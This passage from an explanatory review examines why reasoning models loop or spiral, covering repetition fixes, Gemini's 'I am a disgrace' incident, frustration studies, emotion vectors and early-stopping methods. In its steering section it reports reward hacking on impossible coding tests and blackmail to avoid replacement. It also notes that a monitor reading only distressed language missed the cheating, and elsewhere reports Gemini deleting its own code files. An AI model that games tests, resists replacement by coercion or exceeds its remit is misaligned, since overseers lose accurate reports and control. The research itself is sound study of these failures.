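The edits reduced exact repetition, but the models finished less often. In one run, the 31B model used thousands of tokens on the title of one episode of *The Wire*, and wrote "I am looping" without resolving it. The researchers suspect that the models don't know such facts precisely enough, which edits against repetition can't fix.

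A method that trains models against repetition had a similar shortcoming. A small Qwen model looped in 181 of 400 runs before this training and in none after it. But 113 of the 181 runs that had looped still reached the token limit after training.

Penalising repeated tokens while the model writes is simpler, but can make the output worse because good text also repeats tokens. With a strong penalty, E4B invented commands in a programming task, and wrote "I cannot help with thus" because the penalty had made "that" less likely. A milder penalty left the code intact and helped the edited 26B model finish 32 of its 48 long runs, up from 9.

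### Models that linger near almost-correct solutions

*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account, drawn from physics. It studies models that reason without writing anything, by applying the same layers to an internal state repeatedly until their answer stops changing. Most are small networks built for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, but one is a 140-million-parameter language model that the researchers adapted to an arithmetic game.

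Researchers gave a model the same puzzle many times, changing only the model's starting state, and counted the passes it needed to settle. On easy puzzles, similar starting states needed similar numbers of passes. On hard ones, a tiny change in the starting state could make the model need many times more passes. When the researchers mapped these counts, the map had fractal boundaries, which kept showing fine detail as they zoomed in.

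The slow runs passed close to saddle points. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where a ball rolling down from the ridge slows almost to a stop before rolling off to one side. Lai and colleagues decoded the model's state near these points and found answers that were nearly right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route that led to a dead end.

They also trained a small model to solve systems of equations and watched the saddle points form. Early in training, the model settled permanently on wrong answers. As it learned to solve the problems, many of those answers became saddle points, which slowed the model down but no longer trapped it. So in this setting, the model lingers near wrong answers partly as a side effect of learning to leave them.

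This has only limited bearing on written reasoning. Lai and colleagues suggest that chains of thought follow similar dynamics, but they didn't test any. Their statistics also leave out cases where more than 1% of the starting states failed to settle in time, so they mostly describe runs that succeed slowly, whereas a spiral often ends in failure. And a model that only updates an internal state doesn't build up a record of its failed attempts. In a written loop, that record makes the next repetition more likely.

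### One mechanism or several?

For verbatim loops, most of the accounts seem to describe one process at different levels. If a model increasingly copies its own text, we would expect the rising probabilities, the growing gap between scores, the attention to recent copies and the nearly identical activations.

But the same repeated text can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) let small Pythia models continue ordinary sentences until they looped. The researchers then wrote prompts that contained the looping phrase twice, which made the models produce the same repetition. When the loop arose from ordinary text, the model gave the repeated words a high probability from the start, and most attention heads slightly favoured them. When the prompt already contained the repeated phrase, the probability started low and rose quickly, while a few heads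 worked against the repetition.

Two heads contributed in both cases. After ordinary text, they reached full strength only once the phrase had appeared twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts the loop and that copying contributes afterwards. They didn't test this by switching the heads off, but it would explain how a hard step, a missing fact and a long string of zeros can all lead to the same kind of loop.

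Endless self-correction is connected to exact repetition, although it became more common in the larger Gemma models as exact repetition became rarer. Some of the self-correcting runs eventually began repeating a fixed phrase, and copying may play a part even before that. In the receipt example, the wording of each restart changes, but "75" and "101" appear every time, and repeating even a single token can make it more likely to appear again.

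## Do expressions of panic or despair play any part in a spiral?

In the receipt example the model keeps repeating numbers, but in some other spirals it repeats apologies, insults to itself or announcements that it is giving up. These expressions might be only a by-product of repeated failure, or they might help keep a spiral going.

### Gemini's "infinite looping bug"

The best-known case is from the summer of 2025, when a Reddit user left Google's Gemini to fix a bug in a compiler and returned to a long log of failed attempts. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* traces how Gemini's comments changed. After its first attempt, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later, it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error. Four attempts after that, it described the session as a marathon, and soon wrote "I am defeated".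 It then made more than 20 further attempts, during which it wrote that it was at its wit's end and was going to have a stroke. In its final report, it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe, and all possible and impossible universes, then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

Other users had similar experiences. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that the engineer Duncan Haldane posted replies in which Gemini wrote that it quit, called itself a fool and said it no longer deserved trust. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) seems to describe the same incident, and adds that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created.

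On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" on X. He wrote that Google was working on a fix and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". He didn't explain what started the loops or why the looping text was so self-critical, and PC Gamer had seen no follow-up when it published its article.

His description fits the 86 repetitions well. Before them, Gemini had written repeatedly that it was a disgrace, changing only what it was a disgrace to. Each statement probably made the shared opening more likely, as happened with the repeated sentences in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. Once the series had reached "everything" and "nothing", few new endings remained, but the opening was still there to copy, and the expression of despair itself became the text that looped.

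"Looping" describes the earlier attempts less well, because the comments kept changing. PC Gamer quotes those comments but not the code, so it isn't clear whether Gemini was repeating a failed fix or trying new ones.

### Distress under repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, elicited similar language from models in a controlled experiment. They gave nine models a task and rejected every answer, over conversations of three to eight turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary requests or simple questions, such as the capital of France. Most rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again", but some were sarcastic or aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 4,000 replies from each model for frustration on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant high frustration. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, scored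 a sample of 260 replies and was within one point of Claude's score 78% of the time.

More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached high frustration. The figure was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself at length, but its replies stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went no further than interjections such as "ugh", and GPT-5.2 remained almost entirely technical. All of these models failed at the same impossible puzzles, so repeated failure alone doesn't produce despairing language.

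Whether a model expresses panic or despair seems to depend heavily on how developers train it to be an assistant. To test this, Soligo and colleagues took frustrated replies from Gemma, cut them short, and reworded them. They then had assistant models from three families continue the replies, along with the base models from before assistant training. When the cut came before any emotional language, the Gemma assistant showed high frustration in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%. The assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Assistant training had therefore increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

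Soligo and colleagues couldn't see Google's training data, so they couldn't identify which part of it caused the instability. Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, call the instability a natural failure of character training, which shapes a model's personality. As their title suggests, a newer Gemma was harder to provoke.

Prompts telling Gemma to stay calm cut its average frustration score on the three-turn puzzles from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still showed high frustration. A small amount of extra training worked much better. Soligo and colleagues made 280 pairs of replies to puzzles, one frustrated and one calm, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the calm reply more likely relative to the frustrated one. High frustration fell from 35% of replies to 0.3%, including on questions unlike those in the training, and scores on maths, science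 and reasoning tests didn't drop. Training on calm replies alone didn't work, perhaps because it never directly made frustrated replies less likely.

The fix works better at preventing distress than at stopping it once it has started. When the researchers cut very frustrated replies 200 tokens before the end and had the trained model continue them, 38% of the continuations still showed high frustration. None of the models recovered consistently. Once despairing text is in the input, it seems to make more despairing text likely, just as repeated text makes more repetition likely. Despair and repetition also overlap at the top of the frustration scale, where one of Gemma's replies consisted largely of a sad face repeated more than 100 times.

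The study doesn't show that distress makes a model repeat failed reasoning. The user asked for every retry, and the judge scored emotional language but didn't check whether the model returned to the same step. A calmer Gemma might retry an impossible puzzle just as often but apologise less.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, on ordinary requests, four rejections raised a model's judged frustration by 4.25 points. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct, calmly narrated maths solutions, and on episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error, reduced that rise by 1.78 points. But rejection hadn't made the model worse at a separate task, correcting arithmetic errors. So frustration in one task doesn't seem to impair error correction in another, though it could still do so within the task that caused it.

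### What the activations show

A model's text is an unreliable guide to its activations. For example, the panic feature in Claude Opus 4.6 was also active in calm reasoning. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active in a fitting context in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. Thrashing occurred in only about 0.03% of training transcripts, so it could account for at most roughly 6% of those episodes, and in most cases the feature was active without this kind of spiral.

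Anthropic also found a feature for frustration, which was active in some thrashing and when Opus 4.6 got stuck on other problems. In one example, the model was trying to work out an integral, I, and arrived at

I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4) = π²/3 − π²/3 + I = I

This is true whatever the value of I, so it gives no information about the integral. The model wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!", remarked that every approach leads back to itself, and called this amazing. The tone is closer to excitement than despair. A third feature, for self-deprecating remarks about slips such as mistyping, was active in many thrashing transcripts, which is unsurprising because they are full of such remarks.

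For later work, Anthropic's researchers used emotion vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to particular emotion words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe how they made them for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and the researchers averaged its activations over each set. For "desperate", the calculation was

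vector = average over desperate stories − average over all emotions

The researchers then removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. A vector counts as active when the model's activations point in a similar direction to it. The readings reflect more than emotional vocabulary, since they changed when only the dose was changed in a message about taking a painkiller.

Some of the vectors were active during pointless rechecking. In one training transcript, Sonnet 4.5 gave 22 words as its final answer, repeated it as its "absolutely final" answer, and then decided to look once more. The "hysterical" vector was highly active in this passage. Sofroniew and colleagues found the transcript by searching for those with the strongest activations, so it doesn't show how often rechecking and this vector occur together.

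Anthropic applied the same method to Claude Mythos Preview and averaged the results over 40 cases of thrashing. The vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. The vectors for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. The negative vectors rose with the first error, so there is little reason to think they caused it. They might have helped prolong the thrashing, or they might only have tracked the complaints the model was writing.

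Two long transcripts show the timing in more detail. In one of about 35,000 tokens, Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved as stated. It quickly saw that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. The "desperate" vector rose as the attempts failed and stayed high while the model wrote that it was giving up and then continued. The vector dropped when the model settled for the trivial case of setting the free variables to zero. The model still went over this approach 56 times, and the vector rose again when it briefly doubted that the approach would work. By the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors were rising, and the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

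The model began its 56 passes over the trivial case after the "desperate" vector had dropped. It can therefore keep going over the same approach without a high reading for "desperate".

In the other transcript, the one with the broken tool, the "frustrated" vector peaked early, as the first dozen commands returned nothing. The "desperate" vector built up gradually over the 847 attempts and then fluctuated. Near the end, the "sorry" vector rose as the model wrote and rewrote an apology for being unable to answer. Desperation may have pushed the model towards its increasingly unusual workarounds. But the model may instead have tried them because it had used up the ordinary options, and written more desperate comments for the same reason.

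In all these cases, failure could explain both the retries and the negative activations. Failure accounts for much of the distress. According to *Section 5*, strong negative affect appeared in about 0.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, mainly after repeated task failures and reasoning failures. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that high expressed distress in that later model peaked at 0.2% of training transcripts. In one of these transcripts, the model found two defensible answers to a probability problem and changed its mind 30 times before choosing. In conversations with users, 94% of the cases with negative affect involved a failed task.

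### Steering a model towards desperation

Steering can separate the two explanations, since the task stays the same. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with Sonnet 4.5 on seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate program could pass. The model could admit this or resort to reward hacking, which means passing the tests in a way that defeats their purpose. They added or subtracted an emotion vector at up to 0.1 times the typical size of the model's activations:

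| Vector | Reward hacking when subtracted (−0.1) | Reward hacking when added (+0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

One task was to add up lists of numbers faster than Python's built-in function can. That function took about 0.0005 seconds on the longest list, and the limit was 0.0001. Without steering, the model cheated 30% of the time. In an honest attempt, it tried several alternatives, concluded that the limit was too strict, and stopped. With the "desperate" vector added at a strength of 0.05, it cheated every time, and with the vector subtracted it never did.

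In the printed example of cheating, the model spotted that the lists in the tests rise in equal steps, so a formula gives the total:

sum = (n/2) × (first number + last number)

The model's program checked only ten points in a list before using the formula, so it would give wrong totals for many other lists. Nothing in the transcript sounds desperate. When the researchers subtracted "calm" instead, the model cheated in a more agitated style, writing things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A monitor that checked only for distressed language would have missed the first case.

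Not all negative emotions have this effect. In a separate test, the model could blackmail a company executive to avoid being replaced. Steering it toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while steering it toward "sad" or "happy" lowered the rate. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* also found more rule-breaking after repeated rejection. Probes trained on unrelated descriptions of setbacks partly predicted this rule-breaking, which fits the steering results.

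These experiments are good evidence that an internal state related to desperation can change what a model does after it fails, but much weaker evidence about why it repeats a failed step. In the list task, the added desperation led the model to abandon its failing approach for a shortcut, which is closer to escaping a spiral than staying in one. Mythos Preview's switch to the trivial case of the inequality looks similar.

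A direct test would be to add or subtract these vectors during thrashing or a long failed proof, and count how often the model returns to the same attempt. Anthropic doesn't report such a test in either system card. A similar count for Gemma before and after its calming fix would also help.

### Learned style, functional state or felt distress?

Models may have learned the distressed language as a style. Many programmers complain online about bugs they can't fix, and a commenter quoted by Engadget suggests that Gemini picked up the habit from them. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* reports another theory, that the model learned from gloomy fictional robots such as Marvin the Paranoid Android. Nobody has traced Gemini's replies to particular training texts. But base models from three families all produced some distressed language, and assistant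 training then increased or reduced it, as we would expect of a learned style.

Distressed language can contribute to a spiral even if it is only a style. A page of self-criticism takes up space the model could have used for the problem. The continuations of Gemma's distressed replies suggest that it also makes further self-criticism likely.

Another reading is that the model has a functional state, meaning an internal state that affects its behaviour in some of the ways an emotion affects a person's. The best evidence for this is the steering results, especially that the model cheated without using any emotional language, which a purely verbal habit can't explain. The model could have both a functional state and a learned style, because to predict human writing it has to learn how desperate people act as well as how they talk, which may include cutting corners.

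Such a state would still differ from a human mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's. They found no lasting mood belonging to the assistant, although the model can look back at earlier emotional passages and so act consistently over a long transcript. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to calling these states emotions because an emotion in animals and people reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the paper finds only that Claude's representations adjust its output. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the states change behaviour.

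The model might also feel distress. None of the experiments can establish this, because a state could affect behaviour in all the ways described without the model feeling anything. Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave the question open, as do Soligo and colleagues.

Models' own statements don't settle whether they feel distress during a spiral. When a journalist at Android Authority asked Gemini about its self-critical replies, it denied having feelings and blamed an infinite looping bug. It also mentioned the news coverage, so it was probably repeating Google's explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 told Anthropic that thrashing was a plausible candidate for a bad experience, because the model works out what is right and can't act on it. That is a reasonable argument about what might cause suffering, but it isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 had observed any in itself. (There is little doubt that people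 feel distress when they ruminate.) Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has welfare at all, but investigates in case it does.

This uncertainty matters for how developers respond, because training a model to sound calm could hide a harmful state without removing it, as both research teams warn. In Gemma, at least, the fix seems to have changed more than the wording. It worked when Soligo and colleagues changed only layers 30 to 35, but not when they changed only layer 40 onwards, which suggests that it acted before the final choice of words. Their measurements from the middle layers also showed less negative emotion, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. This result may not carry over to stronger models, which might be better at separating what they express from what drives their behaviour.

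It is safer to remove the cause of the failure where possible. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative affect to find and correct badly framed tasks. Correcting these tasks is worthwhile whether or not the model feels anything, because trying to prove an unprovable inequality, for example, wastes thousands of tokens.

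## Does the model carry a signal that it is stuck or finished, and can that signal stop it?

If a model's activations indicated that its answer was right or that more attempts were pointless, it could use that signal to stop and avoid many spirals. Duan and colleagues predicted some loops from activations, but with many false alarms. Other researchers have looked for signs that an answer is correct and tried several ways of making models stop sooner. Whether these methods work is also evidence about why models keep going.

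### Reading correctness from activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models to estimate the probability that an intermediate answer was right. They split each chain of thought where the model wrote something like "wait" or "alternatively", then merged the pieces until each contained an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash checked these answers against the correct ones. Each probe's input was the last layer's activations at the end of a piece.

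The main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

These are the results for DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are sets of maths problems in order of difficulty, and KnowLogic is a set of logic questions:

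| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

So the model contains this information, at least for maths, and a probe trained on one set of maths problems works fairly well on other sets. The highest AUC, above 0.9, was for a 32B model on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

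The probes' probabilities are less dependable on new kinds of problem. When training and test problems came from the same set, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers was mostly below 0.1, and at most 0.14. For probes trained on the other sets and tested on AIME, the gap was between 0.25 and 0.31. A system that stopped whenever such a probe gave an answer a 90% chance of being correct would often stop on a wrong answer.

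### Does the probe know more than a careful reader?

A probe could do well without detecting anything about the answer itself. For example, it might detect only how hard the question is, since models answer easy questions correctly more often.

Some of the signal seems to be a forecast. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the model's hidden states predicted, before the model wrote any code, whether its program would pass the tests.

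The probe's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length alone. No program existed yet, so the probe can't have been detecting the result of checking one. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar signal within the first few tokens of reasoning, even after balancing problem difficulty, and concludes that models track their own progress. But there is hardly any progress to track after a few tokens, so the signal seems better described as a forecast of success.

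The written text may also be as informative as the activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer, a probe on the activations predicted with an AUC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. A classifier based on word frequencies in the question and those 48 tokens reached 0.641, but a language model fine-tuned to make the prediction from the same text reached 0.770. The sample contained just 45 wrong answers, so the test could have missed a modest difference between the probe and the fine-tuned model in either direction.

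Other probes detect whether the model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. In an example from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the model is asked what the term "New World Order" meant. From the first step, the probe predicts the model's final choice with high confidence, while the model writes that it needs to recall the term. *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses a probe to detect whether the final answer has already appeared in the reasoning, which requires no answer key.

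None of these signals directly indicates that a model is stuck. In the receipt example, a good correctness probe would give 101 a low score, which is a reason to try again. To recognize that it is stuck, the model would also need to detect that its next attempt is likely to fail in the same way.

### Right answers in the middle of a trace

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues at Beihang University and ByteDance measured how early correct answers appear in a model's reasoning. They divided the position of the first step containing the correct answer by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it reached the answer. In three open models, more than half of the correct responses to a set of 500 maths problems had a ratio below 1. In one response, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and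 wrote another 452.

Some of that extra text is useful, because a right answer may be a guess worth checking when it first appears. But the researchers also found that models can reach right answers in less text when a search chooses among possible paths.

The search keeps several partial traces and ranks them by their average log-probability,

Φ = (1/k) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | everything before it)

where k is the number of tokens so far. In an invented example, path A has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and path B has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Greedy decoding takes path B because its first token is more likely. But path A has the better average, at −0.30 compared with −0.63.

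The search ends when the stop token, a special token that closes the reasoning, appears among the candidates. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B on 100 problems, with four paths kept at a time:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Keep paths with the best average | 92% | 2,609 |
| Keep paths with the likeliest newest token | 79% | 2,129 |
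| Same, but stop only if the stop token ranks in the top half | 89% | 2,609 |

When paths were chosen by the average likelihood of their tokens, the stop token was usually the most likely next token as soon as it became a candidate. When only the newest token's likelihood was used, the stop token often became a candidate while other tokens were still more likely, and stopping at that point cut off useful reasoning.

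Huang, Xia and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this. Their results show that decoding can miss shorter, better paths. But the search changes what the model writes, so a confident stop on one path doesn't show that the model had the same signal at token 500 of its ordinary trace. A high average token probability also isn't a reliable sign of good reasoning. Once a model is stuck repeating the same text verbatim, nearly every token has a probability close to 1, so the loop would score extremely well.

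### Why a model may not use the signal

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model already used the correctness signal well by cutting off its reasoning at the first answer that the probe scored above a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% without lowering accuracy. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers reached about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for stopping with the probe.

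The model therefore often continued after its activations contained good evidence that it had finished. This is possible because a probe and the output layer can read different things from the same activations. As in the seahorse example, each token's score is a dot product with the last layer's activations, h, so

score of "stop" − score of "wait" = (vector for "stop" − vector for "wait") · h

Suppose h has two numbers, and the first measures how likely the answer is to be right. The vector for "stop" is (1, 2) and the vector for "wait" is (1, 3). If h is (3, 1), "stop" scores 5 and "wait" scores 6. If the first number rises to 10, they score 12 and 13, still one apart. A probe would detect a large change, but the model would be exactly as likely to write "wait" as before.

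Training has to link correctness to stopping, but rewarding only the final answer does little to create that link. A model that stops at a right answer earns the same reward as one that checks the answer three more times.

A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 task-model pairs. In five of them, adding a direction to the activations steered the output even though three decoding methods, including a probe, had failed to read the answer.

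Changing a model's activations is a better test of whether it uses the information in them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied single hidden states from a chain of thought into a run where the model answered directly. On average, 17% of the states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparable test for stopping, such as strengthening the correctness direction to see whether the model ends its reasoning sooner.

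### Banning "wait"

If models keep going because they write words like "wait", removing those words should help. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tried this with a method called NoWait. They listed words that often open a new stretch of reasoning, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check", and lowered their scores so far that the model almost never chose them. These are the results on AIME 2025:

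| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The paper's headline reduction in reasoning length, up to 27% to 51%, covers text, images and video. On maths problems in text, reasoning became 13% to 31% shorter. The largest reduction, 60%, came on a set of image problems, where accuracy also fell by 7 percentage points. The accuracy gains in the table are small. QwQ-32B's improvement amounts to two more correct answers out of 150, from five runs on 30 problems.

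The models still checked their work without the banned words. In one example, Qwen3-32B originally worked through the same algebra five times. With NoWait, it rejected a false root and checked its solution in the original equations once. So the words seem to trigger some unnecessary rechecks, but a model doesn't need them to reflect.

Smaller Qwen3 models, trained by distillation, lost more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025 under the ban. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend more on the wording of the traces they learned from. Size could also explain part of the difference, because the model trained with reinforcement learning was larger.

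### Inserting the stop token

A more direct remedy is to insert the stop token as soon as the model seems to have an answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models carry on reasoning in the part of the response meant for the answer, then write a second stop token. They tested two methods of choosing when to stop. DEER gets a trial answer when the model writes "wait" and stops if the model is confident in it. DynaSoR gets trial answers at regular intervals and stops when they agree. A second stop token appeared in this share of responses, averaged over five benchmarks:

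| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |

This never happened when the models ended their reasoning themselves, and it became more common as the forced stop removed more of the reasoning. On AIME problems where the 14B distilled model carried on after a stop by DEER, it typically wrote 4,674 tokens and 22 "waits" before the second stop token. After that token, it wrote 463 tokens and no "waits".

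Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens attended too little to the inserted stop token. To test this, they added a constant to its attention score. For the 14B model, this multiplied the stop token's weight relative to any other token's by about 55 (e⁴ ≈ 55). With DEER, the share of responses with a second stop token fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer section shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Boosting attention to other nearby tokens didn't have this effect. But in QwQ-32B, the share fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%, so its extra stop tokens probably have another cause, perhaps its training.

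Preventing the model from writing a second stop token made things worse. Answer sections grew to 2,189 tokens because the ban removed a sign that the model was still reasoning but did not stop the reasoning.

Some of that continued reasoning was useful. On 99 MATH problems where the 14B model had kept reasoning, boosting attention to the stop token reduced accuracy from 92% to 80%. DEER had evidently stopped the model too soon in some of these cases, so a stop token works better when the model has finished reasoning.

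### Do long traces cause wrong answers?

*Know When to Stop* reports that on hard problems, responses from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, fell into two groups by length. Responses under 2,000 tokens were correct 88% of the time, while those of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens were correct 0.6% of the time.

A model normally stops when it has an answer it accepts, so the long traces are largely attempts in which it hadn't found one. Harder problems also produce both longer traces and more mistakes. The lower accuracy of long traces therefore doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the errors. Cutting every trace at 2,000 tokens would save a lot of computing, but it wouldn't raise the accuracy of the long ones to 88%.

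*Know When to Stop* partly addresses this by comparing traces of similar length. In the shortest fifth of the model's AIME 2024 traces, the wrong ones had 14.6 repeated calculations per 100 words and the correct ones had 4.9. In the next fifth, the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. The difference disappeared only in the longest fifth. Length alone can't explain the difference, but problem difficulty could, because the comparison doesn't match traces by problem.

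### Changing what the model learns from its attempts

A training experiment can test cause more directly. Huang, Xia and colleagues kept the usual reward for correct answers but changed the attempts used in training. For each problem, two of the eight attempts came from a version of their search that compares whole reasoning steps, and the other six came from ordinary sampling. They trained the 7B distilled model this way and compared it with the same model after ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, they got these results:

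| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 3,871 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 92.0% | 3,219 |
| GRPO with two searched attempts | 93.0% | 2,141 |

So the model could learn to stop earlier without a new reward, once its training included good short attempts. Accuracy sometimes fell, though. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that Qwen3-8B halved its output on AIME 2025 without losing accuracy, but the research paper shows a drop from 67.3% to 66.0%.

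*Know When to Stop* changes how training assigns credit within an attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, even if the model found the right answer and then abandoned it. The new method, DASH, divides the attempt at each intermediate answer. It uses the attempt's advantage, A, as follows:

- stretch ending in a right answer: +|A| × d
- stretch ending in a wrong answer: −|A| × w

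Here d starts at 1 and shrinks when the model keeps confirming the same right answer. The penalty weight w starts at 1 and rises to 3 as a wrong stretch continues.

Suppose a model checking the receipt first gets 101, corrects it to 111, then changes back to 101. If the attempt has an advantage of −0.58, GRPO discourages all of it equally, including the correction. DASH gives +0.58 to the stretch that led to 111. The stretch back to 101 gets −0.58 at first and −1.74 by the end. The text before the first answer gets a small positive value because this attempt found the right answer at some point.

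On four sets of maths problems, the 4B model averaged 57.0% after GRPO and 57.5% with DASH added. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to remove a bias in how training treats long answers, raised the average from 58.1% to 59.5%. The paper's conclusion claims that DASH achieves the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but on that set Dr. GRPO scored 50.3% alone and 47.5% with DASH.

Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO reduced explicit changes of approach from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while the average length stayed almost the same. This supports the idea that rewarding whole attempts teaches some unhelpful switching. But accuracy improved only slightly, which suggests that credit assignment is only part of the problem. The method also needs training problems with known answers.

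### Retraining the token that starts a loop

The most targeted remedy, called Antidoom, changes the model's preferences at a single token. Liquid AI, a developer of small language models, described it in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* in July 2026. The company generated responses to hard prompts and looked for passages that repeated at least four times. It then found the first token of the first repeat and collected up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own ranking. Finally, it trained the model to make those alternatives more likely at that position, while trying to leave everything else unchanged.

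Liquid AI reports that the share of responses that looped fell from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding, and from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its own 2.6B model. Scores on other tests also rose. The company attributes this rise entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training taught the models no new maths or programming.

The company's explanation is that training makes certain tokens too likely in general, so an uncertain model falls back on them. Its own counts give this only limited support. These were the most common tokens at the start of a loop in the 2.6B model:

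| Token | Share of loops it started |
|---|---|
| the | 11.4% |
| So | 4.5% |
| Alternatively | 3.2% |
| Wait | 2.6% |
| But | 2.5% |

Together they started only about a quarter of the loops, and "wait" and "alternatively" started fewer than 6%. "The" is one of the most common words in English, so it would probably start the most loops even if loops began at random. A fairer test would compare each token's share of loop starts with how often it appears in normal reasoning.

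After one round of training, other tokens began to trigger loops elsewhere. The company found that another round could help, but training for too long often created new loops as well. We would expect this if the model still didn't know what to do next at those points, because choosing a better token can prevent a loop but can't supply the missing step.

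## Do a model's explanations of its own reasoning match what produced it?

A signal in a model's activations may have no effect on when the model stops or what it writes about itself, so a model's stated reason for retrying has to be checked against what happened inside it. Psychologists had already faced the same problem with people's explanations of their own behavior.

### The stocking experiment

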